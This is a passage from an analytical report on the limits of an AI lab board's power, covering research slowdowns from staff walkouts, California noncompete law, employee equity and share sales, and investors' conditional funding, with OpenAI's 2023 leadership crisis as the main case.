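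For a 95% walkout, the formula probably understates the loss. It assumes that training runs keep growing on schedule, but they need staff to run them. If the third of progress that comes from larger training runs slows as much as the rest, the lab loses 81% of its pace instead of 54%. The loss also depends on whether compute can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One of their models indicates that it can, but the second, which accounts for the growing size of leading experiments, indicates that compute and researchers are both needed. If the second is right, a lab with full data centres and hardly any researchers would do even worse than the formula suggests.

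These losses can be applied to the earlier example of a board that values the company at 100 and its decision at 40. Suppose today's products account for 30 of the 100 and future models for 70, and that the value of future models falls in proportion to the pace of progress. Losing 30% of the researchers, including the best, then reduces the company's value by about 20, which is less than the decision is worth, so the board should hold firm. A 95% walkout reduces it by about 38 if average researchers leave and larger training runs continue, and by about 57 if those runs slow as well. The first loss is just under 40 and the second is well over it. If AI could do half the research unsupervised, the same walkout would reduce the company's value by only about 14.

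How far the lab falls behind depends on how soon it can hire and train replacements. If that takes a year, a lab slowed by 29% ends up about three and a half months behind where it would have been, and one slowed by 81% ends up almost ten months behind. Customers can switch to a rival's model well before then, so the company could lose value faster than it falls behind in research.

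## California's ban on noncompete agreements and the cost of changing labs

Employment law partly determines how soon a lab's former staff can start helping a rival. A noncompete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce such agreements if their length and geographical reach are reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). California does not, so OpenAI's employees in San Francisco could threaten to start at Microsoft within days.

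### The rule and its exceptions

The rule dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of California's *Business and Professions Code*. It voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. Some federal courts had added another exception for "narrow restraints" that left a person free to do most kinds of work in the same field, but the Supreme Court of California rejected it in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008).

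Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and his contract barred him for 18 months from working for certain clients he had served there. When the firm broke up, the bank HSBC bought part of its tax practice and offered him a job, but he refused to sign a release that the deal required. According to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), Andersen then dismissed him and HSBC withdrew its offer. The court held the noncompete void, even though the clause left him free to work for almost anyone else.

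Two state laws that took effect on 1 January 2024 strengthened the rule. AB 1076 wrote the Edwards decision into section 16600 and gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff, including people who had left since the start of 2022, that their noncompetes were void. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) voids a noncompete wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. A researcher who leaves a Boston lab for OpenAI can rely on this in a California court, though a Massachusetts court might still apply Massachusetts law. Neither law was in force in November 2023, but Edwards already protected OpenAI's staff.

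The main exception lets an owner who sells a business's goodwill, or gives up a whole ownership interest in the business, validly promise the buyer not to compete. OpenAI could therefore get a noncompete from a founder whose startup it buys. It could not have used the exception against Altman in 2023, because he had not sold it a business and held no direct stake in it. Employees who sell some of their equity in a tender offer also fall outside the exception, because they keep the rest. An employer cannot easily invent a sale to qualify. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a California appeal court refused to enforce a noncompete against a doctor whose employer had made him buy a small block of shares and promise to sell it back on leaving.

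### What still restrains someone who leaves

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab's training methods and unpublished results can qualify. Under federal law, a court may restrict what someone does in a new job on evidence that the person will misuse secrets, but not merely because of what the person knows. Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's lawyers in a case described below, note that California also rejects the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", under which an employer can argue that a former employee in a similar job could not avoid using its secrets.

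Confidentiality agreements remain valid, but a California court can void one so broad that it keeps a person out of the field.

Section 16600 does not release employees from the loyalty they owe their employer until they leave, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. Employees may plan a move, but senior executives have less freedom to organize one. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the state supreme court held a publisher's president liable for secretly helping a competitor recruit his staff. Altman and Brockman had already left OpenAI when Microsoft made its offer, so they could invite former colleagues with less legal risk than Murati or Lightcap could. Unlike the publisher's president, the executives who signed the staff letter at least told the board what they were threatening to do.

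It is now doubtful whether California employers can enforce contract terms against recruiting former colleagues, because an appeal court struck one down in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018). Employers can still stop a former employee from using trade secrets to win over customers, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

Immigration rules can delay foreign researchers who want to change labs, even when state law leaves them free to move. Workers on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, can start a new job once the new employer files a petition, but those on an O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, must wait for approval. Those who resign without a new sponsor generally have at most 60 days to find one or leave the country. Microsoft would have had to file a separate petition for each visa holder, so its general promise of jobs gave them less security than it gave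 their American colleagues.

### xAI's attempt to use trade secret law

Even without a noncompete, an employer in California can sometimes temporarily stop a departing engineer from working for a competitor. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who intended to join OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued within a week, barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its files. It also barred him from discussing generative AI with OpenAI's staff. For Li, the order was as strict as a noncompete, but it was temporary and rested on evidence about files he had kept.

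xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. It sued that September over a group of employees who had changed companies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, writing that it pointed to eight people who left at around the same time and not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports.

xAI tried again with a narrower complaint, based on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that too in June, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She reasoned that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring, and that xAI had not plausibly shown that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing trade secrets. The word "confidential" on the first slide was not enough, since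 it could have referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment private. Even if they had known, merely receiving a secret without seeking it would not count as misappropriation. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

If its employees walked out, OpenAI would be in the same position as xAI. It might stop a few people who had copied files, but it would need evidence against each of them, and several hundred resignations in the same week would not provide it.

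### Notice periods and noncompetes in Britain

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can restrict departing staff in ways OpenAI cannot. Former employees told Business Insider that staff working on its Gemini models often face six-month noncompetes and that senior researchers may face a year, according to TechSpot. Some spend that time on garden leave, at home on full pay. Under English law, an employer can enforce a noncompete only if it can show that the restriction is reasonable. But according to the Law Gazette, the British government has recognized that workers may obey even a doubtful clause because they fear being sued.

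DeepMind has lost many staff despite these terms. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Zeki Data analysis, which found that in 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left in the past year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including in California, so they can't show how many more would have left London without noncompetes.

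Britain may soon restrict noncompetes. In October 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate so that they no longer stop startups from hiring, but he gave no scope or timetable, according to *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026). The competition authority prefers to ban noncompetes below a salary threshold and limit their length above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). AI researchers would presumably earn too much to benefit from that ban. Even without noncompetes, employers could use long notice periods and garden leave, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted about an earlier proposal.

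A long notice period has an advantage over a noncompete for a board facing a revolt. People serving notice are still employees, so the board would have months to negotiate with them or replace them, although it could not make them work well.

### Do noncompetes keep people in their jobs?

The best-known argument that they do comes from *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), in which the legal scholar Ronald Gilson asked why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Gilson thought California's more open business culture, which others had credited, came from section 16600. Engineers who changed jobs took know-how with them, and trade secret suits were too slow and uncertain to stop it. Each company wanted to keep its own engineers, but all of them gained from being able to hire one another's. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes,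 so its engineers moved less and its companies learned less from one another.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used monthly US survey data from 1994 to 2001 to track job changes among college-educated men in the computer industry. Those living in Silicon Valley were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given month, a difference equal to roughly 40% of the sample's average rate. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests that state law played a part. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than people in other states, although section 16600 covers them too. The law seems to matter most where rivals compete hard for each other's staff, as AI labs do.

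Michigan provided something closer to an experiment than comparisons between states, which can't rule out other differences. In 1985 it repealed an old ban on noncompetes, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers before and after the repeal. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that still didn't enforce noncompetes. The drop was larger among specialists in narrow technical fields, whose skills few other employers could use.

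Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (2022), by Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, found that these workers then changed jobs 11% more often and that the pay of new hires rose by 4%. But *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, found that workers who had signed noncompetes were less likely to leave for a competitor even in states that would not enforce them. Many did not know the law, so the notices that California ordered in 2024 could matter. OpenAI's staff were less likely to make that mistake because lawyers and recruiters were competing to advise them.

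The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, two weeks before it would have taken effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Whether an employer can enforce a noncompete therefore still depends on the state.

An effect of 8% or 11% is modest, and it applies to people who change jobs one at a time. Noncompete law may have a larger effect on a collective threat to leave, because each person who hesitates makes colleagues hesitate too.

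### November 2023 with an enforceable noncompete

If OpenAI had been based in Boston and every employee had signed a 12-month noncompete, the employees who wanted to follow Altman to Microsoft would have had to wait a year. Massachusetts has allowed noncompetes of that length since 2018 if the employer pays at least half of the employee's salary during that period or provides some other agreed compensation. The state does not enforce them against people dismissed without cause, so Altman himself might have been free to join Microsoft at once unless the board could prove that it had cause.

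In the earlier example, an employee would resign only if she expected enough colleagues to resign too, and each point she lost by leaving raised the number she needed by 77. Suppose she would lose 5 points by spending a year away from AI work, 3 from lost pay and 2 from missed research. The table shows how many of the 770 employees she would need to expect to leave before she would leave herself.

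| Situation | Without a noncompete | With a 12-month noncompete |
|---|---|---|
| No joint job offer | 385 | She never leaves |
| Microsoft matches her pay once she starts | 231 | 616 |
| Microsoft also pays her during the wait | Not needed | 385 |

The noncompete changes the threshold more than the offer does, but only because the invented figure for the loss from waiting is larger than the one for the gain from the offer. A more reliable conclusion is that Microsoft could have offset only part of the noncompete's effect with money, because researchers would still have spent a year away from a fast-moving field.

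Only OpenAI could have waived the noncompete, and its directors were the people the staff wanted to remove. Microsoft could have offered to buy a waiver, but directors who were prepared to see the company fail would have had little reason to sell one. It would have been easier to pay the employees while they waited out the noncompete. If their salaries averaged $300,000, a year's pay for all 747 signers would have come to about $224 million, less than 1% of Lightcap's $25 billion estimate for their equity.

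Fighting in court would have been riskier. The order against Li shows that a judge can bar someone from a job within days, and OpenAI could also have sued Microsoft for encouraging OpenAI's staff to break their contracts. But a judge might well have hesitated to keep hundreds of researchers out of work for a year to protect a company they had already left. Microsoft could have promised to cover their legal costs, but cautious employees would probably have waited for a ruling.

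A noncompete would have helped the board less than this suggests, because it can keep people from working for a rival but can't make them work for OpenAI, and their skills would have gone unused for a year. In the earlier case where most of the lost capability went to an owner the board half trusted, the expected loss was 30.8. If a noncompete meant that none of the capability survived elsewhere, a walkout would mean losing the full 70, so the board would be better off only if the noncompete cut the chance of a walkout from 80% to below 44%. If the board instead feared the new owner, as in the case with an expected loss of 81.2, a noncompete would leave it better off even if a walkout were certain. By Murati's account, the directors cared above all about keeping AGI out of Altman's hands, which puts them closer to the second case.

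Employees would probably have circulated the letter in Boston too, since they gave up so little by signing it. But the directors could have held out longer and offered to waive the noncompetes in exchange for better terms, perhaps a different successor or more say over the new board. They would have been less likely to keep Altman out for good, because they would still have needed people to run the company.

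The job offer explains the growth of the revolt better than California law alone does, since the law was the same on the Friday, when only a few people resigned, as on the Monday, when nearly everyone threatened to. Toner testified that the offer changed the board's calculation. But the offer was so persuasive because staff could have accepted it immediately, which the law made possible. The law is also the more lasting constraint. A future board may not face a company able to hire everyone, but it will almost certainly face employees who are free to leave. Employers can make leaving expensive in other ways, chiefly through unvested equity. Moving OpenAI's headquarters to another state would not avoid the law, because employees who stayed in California would keep its protection.

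## How vesting, share sales and equity conversion affect employees' bargaining power

OpenAI cannot forbid its employees to join a rival, but it can give them a financial reason to stay. It pays them partly in equity that vests over several years, and an employee who resigns keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

Equity, vested or not, gives employees a reason to oppose a board decision that would lower the company's value, so it makes them more likely to sign a protest letter. Only unvested equity makes leaving expensive, which makes employees who hold it less likely to resign if the board ignores the letter.

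### Profit units and the share sale of 2023

Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity* describes PPUs, which employees held until October 2025, as functionally similar to profit interest units, another equity-like form of pay. While OpenAI had no profits to share, a PPU was worth whatever an investor would pay for it.

Employees could not sell their equity to an investor of their choice without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI (2025) warns that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. The restriction also covers pledging equity, so employees could not freely borrow against it. In practice, they had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organized at a set price.

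PPUs did make leaving easier in one respect, because employees who resigned did not need cash to keep their vested units. Unlike stock options, PPUs did not require holders to pay to exercise them, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a leaflet from the wealth adviser Aspiriant.

OpenAI completed one tender offer in 2023, in which investors bought units from some of the staff, Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. By November it was preparing another, led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion. Earlier sales had valued the company at $29 billion, so employees could hope for almost three times the old price. Then the board dismissed Altman. After he returned, the sale closed at the expected price in February 2024, instead of in 2023 as originally planned, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees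 Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

The sale gave staff a strong financial reason to want the dismissal reversed, and at least one of them admitted this to reporters. It also helps explain why they asked for Altman's return instead of leaving for Microsoft, which had only verbally promised to replace their equity. But it cannot explain the whole revolt. In later sales, OpenAI let people sell only equity they had held for two years. If a similar rule applied in 2023, many recent hires had nothing to sell, yet 97% of the staff signed the letter. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal despite holding about $4 billion in vested units. People who cared about the mission and people who cared about the payout would both have signed, so the signatures cannot show how common each motive was.

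### Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity, which normally belongs to the employee for good. Departing staff had to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage of the report that the software developer Willison quotes. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which carries the opening of Vox's second report, adds that people had to decide fairly quickly, with millions of dollars at stake for some.

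The threat to employees' vested equity rested on papers they had signed when they joined, which required them to sign a general release, a waiver of legal claims, within 60 days of leaving. According to Business Insider, Altman also signed documents in April 2023 that set up the company holding employees' equity and gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take it back. An employment lawyer quoted in the article called a threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Altman apologized and wrote that he "did not know this was happening", but Gizmodo pointed out that the leaked documents bore executives' signatures.

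These terms already existed when 747 employees signed a letter threatening to leave in November 2023. The directors could in principle have warned employees that they might lose vested as well as unvested units, but there is no sign that they considered it. A warning would have confirmed the staff's low opinion of the board, and OpenAI would have had to defend the policy in court against hundreds of people at once. The terms were better suited to silencing people who left one at a time. Few employees seem to have noticed the terms before 2024, so they probably deterred hardly anyone from signing.

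Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel former employees' vested equity. It told them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also removed the wording from its standard exit contract and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson*, 2024). A few people had already refused to sign one.

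The company kept a milder hold over former staff, because it still decided who could sell and when. Its early tender offers had penalized people who joined competitors. OpenAI said in June 2024 that current and former employees would take part equally from then on. In its next sale, however, every eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million of stock, while former employees could count on selling only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell, Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*. Leaving could therefore delay the sale of up to $8 million of stock, even though former employees kept their shares.

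### From capped units to ordinary shares

The 2025 recapitalization removed the profit cap, which gave employees more to lose from a cautious board. For example, an employee who already expected her grant to reach a $10 million cap would lose little if the board slowed the company down a bit. If she holds ordinary shares, any fall in the company's value reduces her wealth, however valuable the company has become.

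Newer grants are often restricted stock units, a promise of shares on vesting. Aspiriant notes that the tax authorities may treat these as ordinary income when holders can sell, but usually tax gains on PPUs at capital gains rates. Employees with newer grants therefore keep less of each dollar. A competitor's stock units have much the same drawback, so the tax difference does little to keep employees at OpenAI.

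Conversion did not let employees sell whenever they liked. OpenAI has continued to organize the sales, and they have become much larger.

| Sale | Buyer | Company valuation | Amount | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | $86 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million each, about 400 people eligible |
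| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million each, more than 600 sellers |
| August 2026 | OpenAI itself | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Unknown |

### Who has cashed out

Published valuations for the October 2025 sale conflict. The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026) gives a valuation of $852 billion, while Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026) gives about $400 billion. The correct figure is $500 billion, which Ghaffary (2025) reported in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* when the deal closed. The $852 billion valuation came from a funding round that OpenAI completed around the end of March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).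 News sites that wrote about the employee sale in May 2026, after that round, evidently used the newer valuation.

About 75 people each sold the maximum of $30 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Together they received $2.25 billion, a third of the total. All sellers averaged about $11 million, and those below the limit averaged about $8 million.

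Even if these 600 sellers all still worked at OpenAI, they would make up only 13% of its 2026 workforce of about 4,500. Goldman put the staff at just over 2,000 in December 2024, so more than half of the present employees have probably joined since then. If the two-year holding rule still applied in August 2026, none of those newcomers could sell any shares. A few hundred people at OpenAI therefore have millions in cash, while a few thousand still hold most of their wealth in equity they haven't sold.

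Employees also sold only about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion in shares that OpenAI had approved for sale, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Ghaffary's source thought this might show confidence in the company. Keeping the shares also left employees with more to lose from anything the board did next.

In 2023 outside investors were going to buy employees' shares, and they could back out when the board dismissed Altman. In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. When the company is the buyer, outside investors can't cancel the sale, and the directors can promise that it will go ahead whatever happens to the chief executive, as long as OpenAI has the cash.

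### The end of the vesting cliff

Technology companies commonly vest equity grants over four years, with nothing vesting until a quarter does at 12 months. OpenAI shortened this initial wait, known as a cliff, to six months in April 2025. That December, it told staff it was ending the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, then head of applications, said the change should encourage new employees to take risks.

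Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, considers the change a concession to a fierce hiring market. For decades, the cliff had kept people at startups, and Walker infers that OpenAI feared missing good recruits more than it feared that some would leave after six months with a large sum.

Blockport's *600+ OpenAI employees sell shares as valuation hits $852B* puts average stock pay at around $1.5 million. If that is a yearly figure, a four-year grant is worth roughly $6 million and vests at about $125,000 a month. Under the old rule, a new employee who resigned after 11 months lost the whole grant. Now she keeps nearly $1.4 million and gives up the other $4.6 million, so the new rule weakens OpenAI's hold on new staff but does not remove it. The change makes no difference to anyone who has been there longer than a year.

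### The delayed stock market listing

A public listing would let employees sell shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. In June 2026, the month OpenAI filed to go public, Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. In September he told an interviewer that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad moment, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it was raising money privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had reportedly received $11 billion by early November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly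 raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

Employees would probably not be able to sell everything on the first day. Companies that go public usually ask insiders to accept a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, traditionally of 180 days. OpenAI has published no lock-up terms. Many recent ones have been looser than the tradition. Nine of the 15 largest technology listings of 2021 dropped the rigid six-month ban, according to Ryan, in *Where Has the IPO Lockup Gone?*

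SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, has one of the most complicated lock-ups on record, with 15 separate sale dates. Most shareholders can sell in stages over the first 180 days, while Musk must wait 366 days. Hans Tung, an investor in SpaceX and Anthropic, thinks OpenAI might choose something similar because of its size, though he had no inside information (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk can’t sell a single SpaceX share for a year*).

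Employees cannot sell their shares during a lock-up, but they can still resign and keep the shares that have vested. A lock-up would be an awkward time for a board to do anything drastic, because staff would see the share price react within minutes while they were still unable to sell.

### One employee's choice at three dates

Suppose an engineer joined OpenAI in late 2021. The board dismisses a popular chief executive, and the engineer expects her equity to lose 30% of its value if the dismissal stands. She will sign a protest letter if the dismissal threatens more than $250,000 of her equity. If the board refuses to reverse it, she will resign when a rival's offer is worth more than the unvested equity she would give up. The example assumes she can count on enough colleagues doing the same, so there is no coordination problem. All the figures are invented except the $6 million grant and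 the $11 million in cash, which matches the average payout of October 2025. They ignore tax, and the last column assumes a steady share price before the dismissal and no new grants.

| | November 2023 | Late 2026 | Late 2028, listed, lock-up over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested but unsold equity | $2 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Unvested equity | $2 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Cash already taken | None | $11 million | $23 million |
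| Rival's offer | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Loss on her equity if the dismissal stands | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Unvested equity lost by leaving, after the fall | $1.4 million | $4.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Does she sign? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does she leave if the board refuses? | Yes | No | Yes |

When the employee signs the threat to leave in November 2023, she is willing to carry it out only because Microsoft offers to replace her unvested units in full. If her best offer had been a job with $1 million in equity, she would have signed but stayed. The exit terms could also have kept her from leaving, had she known about them. Her vested units are worth $1.4 million after the fall in their value, so a chance above about 43% of losing them would have outweighed Microsoft's offer, unless Microsoft agreed to cover that loss too.

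By late 2026 she has four times as much to lose from the dismissal, so she is even keener to sign. But her threat to leave is now a bluff, since leaving would cost her $4.2 million and bring in only $3 million. Two years later she has sold most of her shares and half of her last grant has vested, so she is free to leave. OpenAI could keep her by granting enough new stock to bring the unvested total back to $6 million.

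Unvested equity gives employees the least reason to stay when the board's decision most reduces the share price. If she expected the late 2026 dismissal to cut the price by more than half, she would expect her $6 million to be worth less than the rival's $3 million, and she would leave. Fear of a walkout could also cause such a fall, which would make a walkout more likely.

Sometimes she would neither sign a letter nor resign. If the board delayed a model and the share price fell by 1%, she would lose $160,000 in late 2026 and $40,000 at the other two dates, which is too little to make her sign. She also has no reason to resign if working under the present leaders is worth $1 million to her, because they are still there. A longer delay that lowered the price by 5% would cost her $200,000 in 2023 and $800,000 in late 2026. She would ignore it in 2023 but sign a letter against it in late 2026,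 although she would not leave.

### Does equity now help the staff or the board?

The argument that equity has further limited the board's power starts from that longer delay. Staff with more at stake will object to more kinds of decision, including safety decisions that would have drawn no objection in 2023. Equity also gives people in research, sales and product a common grievance, which a workforce of 4,500 might otherwise lack. Their leaders have an even stronger motive. Brockman said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, so a 1% fall in their value would cost him $300 million.

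Equity has arguably raised the ceiling on the board's power, because employees now lose more money by leaving. An ordinary employee with a large unvested grant will leave only for a very good offer. A mass walkout would also hurt those who took part, because most would still own OpenAI shares. If it turned a 30% fall in the share price into a 70% fall, the engineer of late 2026 would lose another $4 million on her vested stock alone. However, this risk deters the organizers of a walkout more than anyone else, since no single resignation moves the share price much.

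An objection to this second case is that rich employees can afford to act on principle. The engineer already has $11 million in cash in late 2026, and leaving would cost her a net $1.2 million. If she cares enough about who runs OpenAI, she can accept that loss and remain very comfortable. Some employees have shown that they don't want all the money. The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* reports that some of those who sold the full $30 million in 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts committed to charity, so they no longer have a personal stake in what those shares are worth.

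Employees who no longer need the money are freer to act on their views, but this does not always favour the staff over the board. They can resign in support of a dismissed chief executive, or support directors who want to slow down, even if that lowers the value of their own shares. They are a minority, though probably one that includes many of the longest-serving researchers.

The board's power depends on how many employees would actually leave, and equity has probably increased that power since 2023 by making most of them less likely to go. But more employees than ever would sign a letter threatening to leave, so the directors might give in sooner than they need to.

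The researchers whom rivals want most are an exception. Ghaffary reports that Meta was offering nine-figure pay in 2025, and an unvested grant of $6 million will not keep someone who can get that much. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it can now offer publicly traded shares, while OpenAI's staff must still wait for the company to arrange a sale. Before a serious confrontation, OpenAI's directors could ask how much unvested equity each of the few hundred most important researchers holds, and what competitors would pay to replace it.

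## Capital already invested and capital still needed

Employees can quit OpenAI at any time, but investors cannot take back the money they have already put in. When a fund buys new shares from OpenAI, the cash goes to the company. If the fund later falls out with the board, it can try to sell the shares, but the buyer pays the fund, and OpenAI has as much cash as before.

An investor's power to leave comes from money OpenAI has not yet received. The investor can stay out of the next funding round or hold back an instalment. Some contracts also let an investor pay less than it promised, or turn its shares into a debt that the company must repay.

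Lenders are in a stronger position than shareholders because they can demand repayment and sue if they don't get it. OpenAI had no debt in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Nearly everyone who had financed the company by then was a shareholder with no right to be repaid.

### What investors could withhold in November 2023

Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and other funds wanted Altman back, and some consulted lawyers about suing the directors. A lawsuit looked weak because OpenAI had warned investors in writing and the directors apparently owed them no legal duty. It would also have taken months, while the dispute lasted five days.

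Thrive had money to withhold, because it had not yet paid for the employees' shares it was about to buy. But if it had pulled out, several hundred employees would have lost a payout, and OpenAI itself would have lost no money. Thrive could hurt the board only by giving the staff another reason to revolt, which helps explain why investors achieved little over the weekend, before the staff had organized.

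Investors could also have refused to fund OpenAI in later years. This was a serious threat to a company that expected to need far more capital, but it would have taken effect slowly, and the directors were making decisions day to day. At least one of them was also willing to see the company fail.

### Money that depended on restructuring

Investors wrote stronger terms into the next two rounds. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to some press accounts, investors could reclaim their money if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years, and according to others, their investment would turn into debt. Either term would have turned shareholders into creditors.

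SoftBank led the next round, of up to $40 billion, in March 2025. It announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Across the two rounds, $26.6 billion, or 57% of the money, depended on a change to OpenAI's legal form.

The table compares these rounds with those of 2026. The sizes and valuations of the first two come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

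| Round | Amount | Valuation | Conditional part | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | $6.6 billion | Restructuring within two years |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | $20 billion | Restructuring by the end of 2025 |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $35 billion | A stock market listing or a technical milestone |
| Autumn 2026, unfinished | $11 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Unknown | Unknown |

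OpenAI used up about $8 billion of cash in 2025, according to the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026). At that rate, the $20 billion at risk in SoftBank's round would have covered two and a half years. But spending was about to rise steeply, and the same sum would have covered less than half of 2026.

### Investor power or management's own terms?

These conditions look like investors forcing a nonprofit board to change the company. The investors had a commercial reason for them, because a cap on profits makes shares less attractive the more the company is already worth.

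But OpenAI's executives negotiated the terms, and they wanted to restructure too. A chief executive who expects resistance from directors or regulators can gain from a contract that makes refusal expensive. He can tell them that $20 billion depends on their answer, rather than argue that he wants the change himself. The directors also approved the terms, so they accepted a penalty for changing their minds later.

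Events in 2025 help separate the two explanations. After talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. SoftBank, which had demanded an end to the profit cap, still paid the rest of its commitment that December, so it evidently accepted a nonprofit that chose the directors. The original plan gave up more of the board's power than SoftBank turned out to require, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders wanted at least part of that change for their own reasons. SoftBank may also have hoped for more and settled for what it could get.

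The conditions therefore gave investors power over their returns, but much less over who runs OpenAI. They also had less force than the law. The attorneys general did not accept the first plan despite the possible loss of $20 billion, and the company changed the plan to avoid losing their consent.

### The $122 billion round and Amazon's condition

Three companies supplied most of the money in the round that closed in March 2026. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each, Bloomberg Law reported. The remaining $12 billion came from Microsoft and about two dozen other investors.

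Amazon owes $35 billion of its $50 billion investment only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, which The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* identifies as AGI. OpenAI could therefore count on at most $87 billion from the round. OpenAI had not gone public by December 2026, so Amazon probably has not yet paid the $35 billion.

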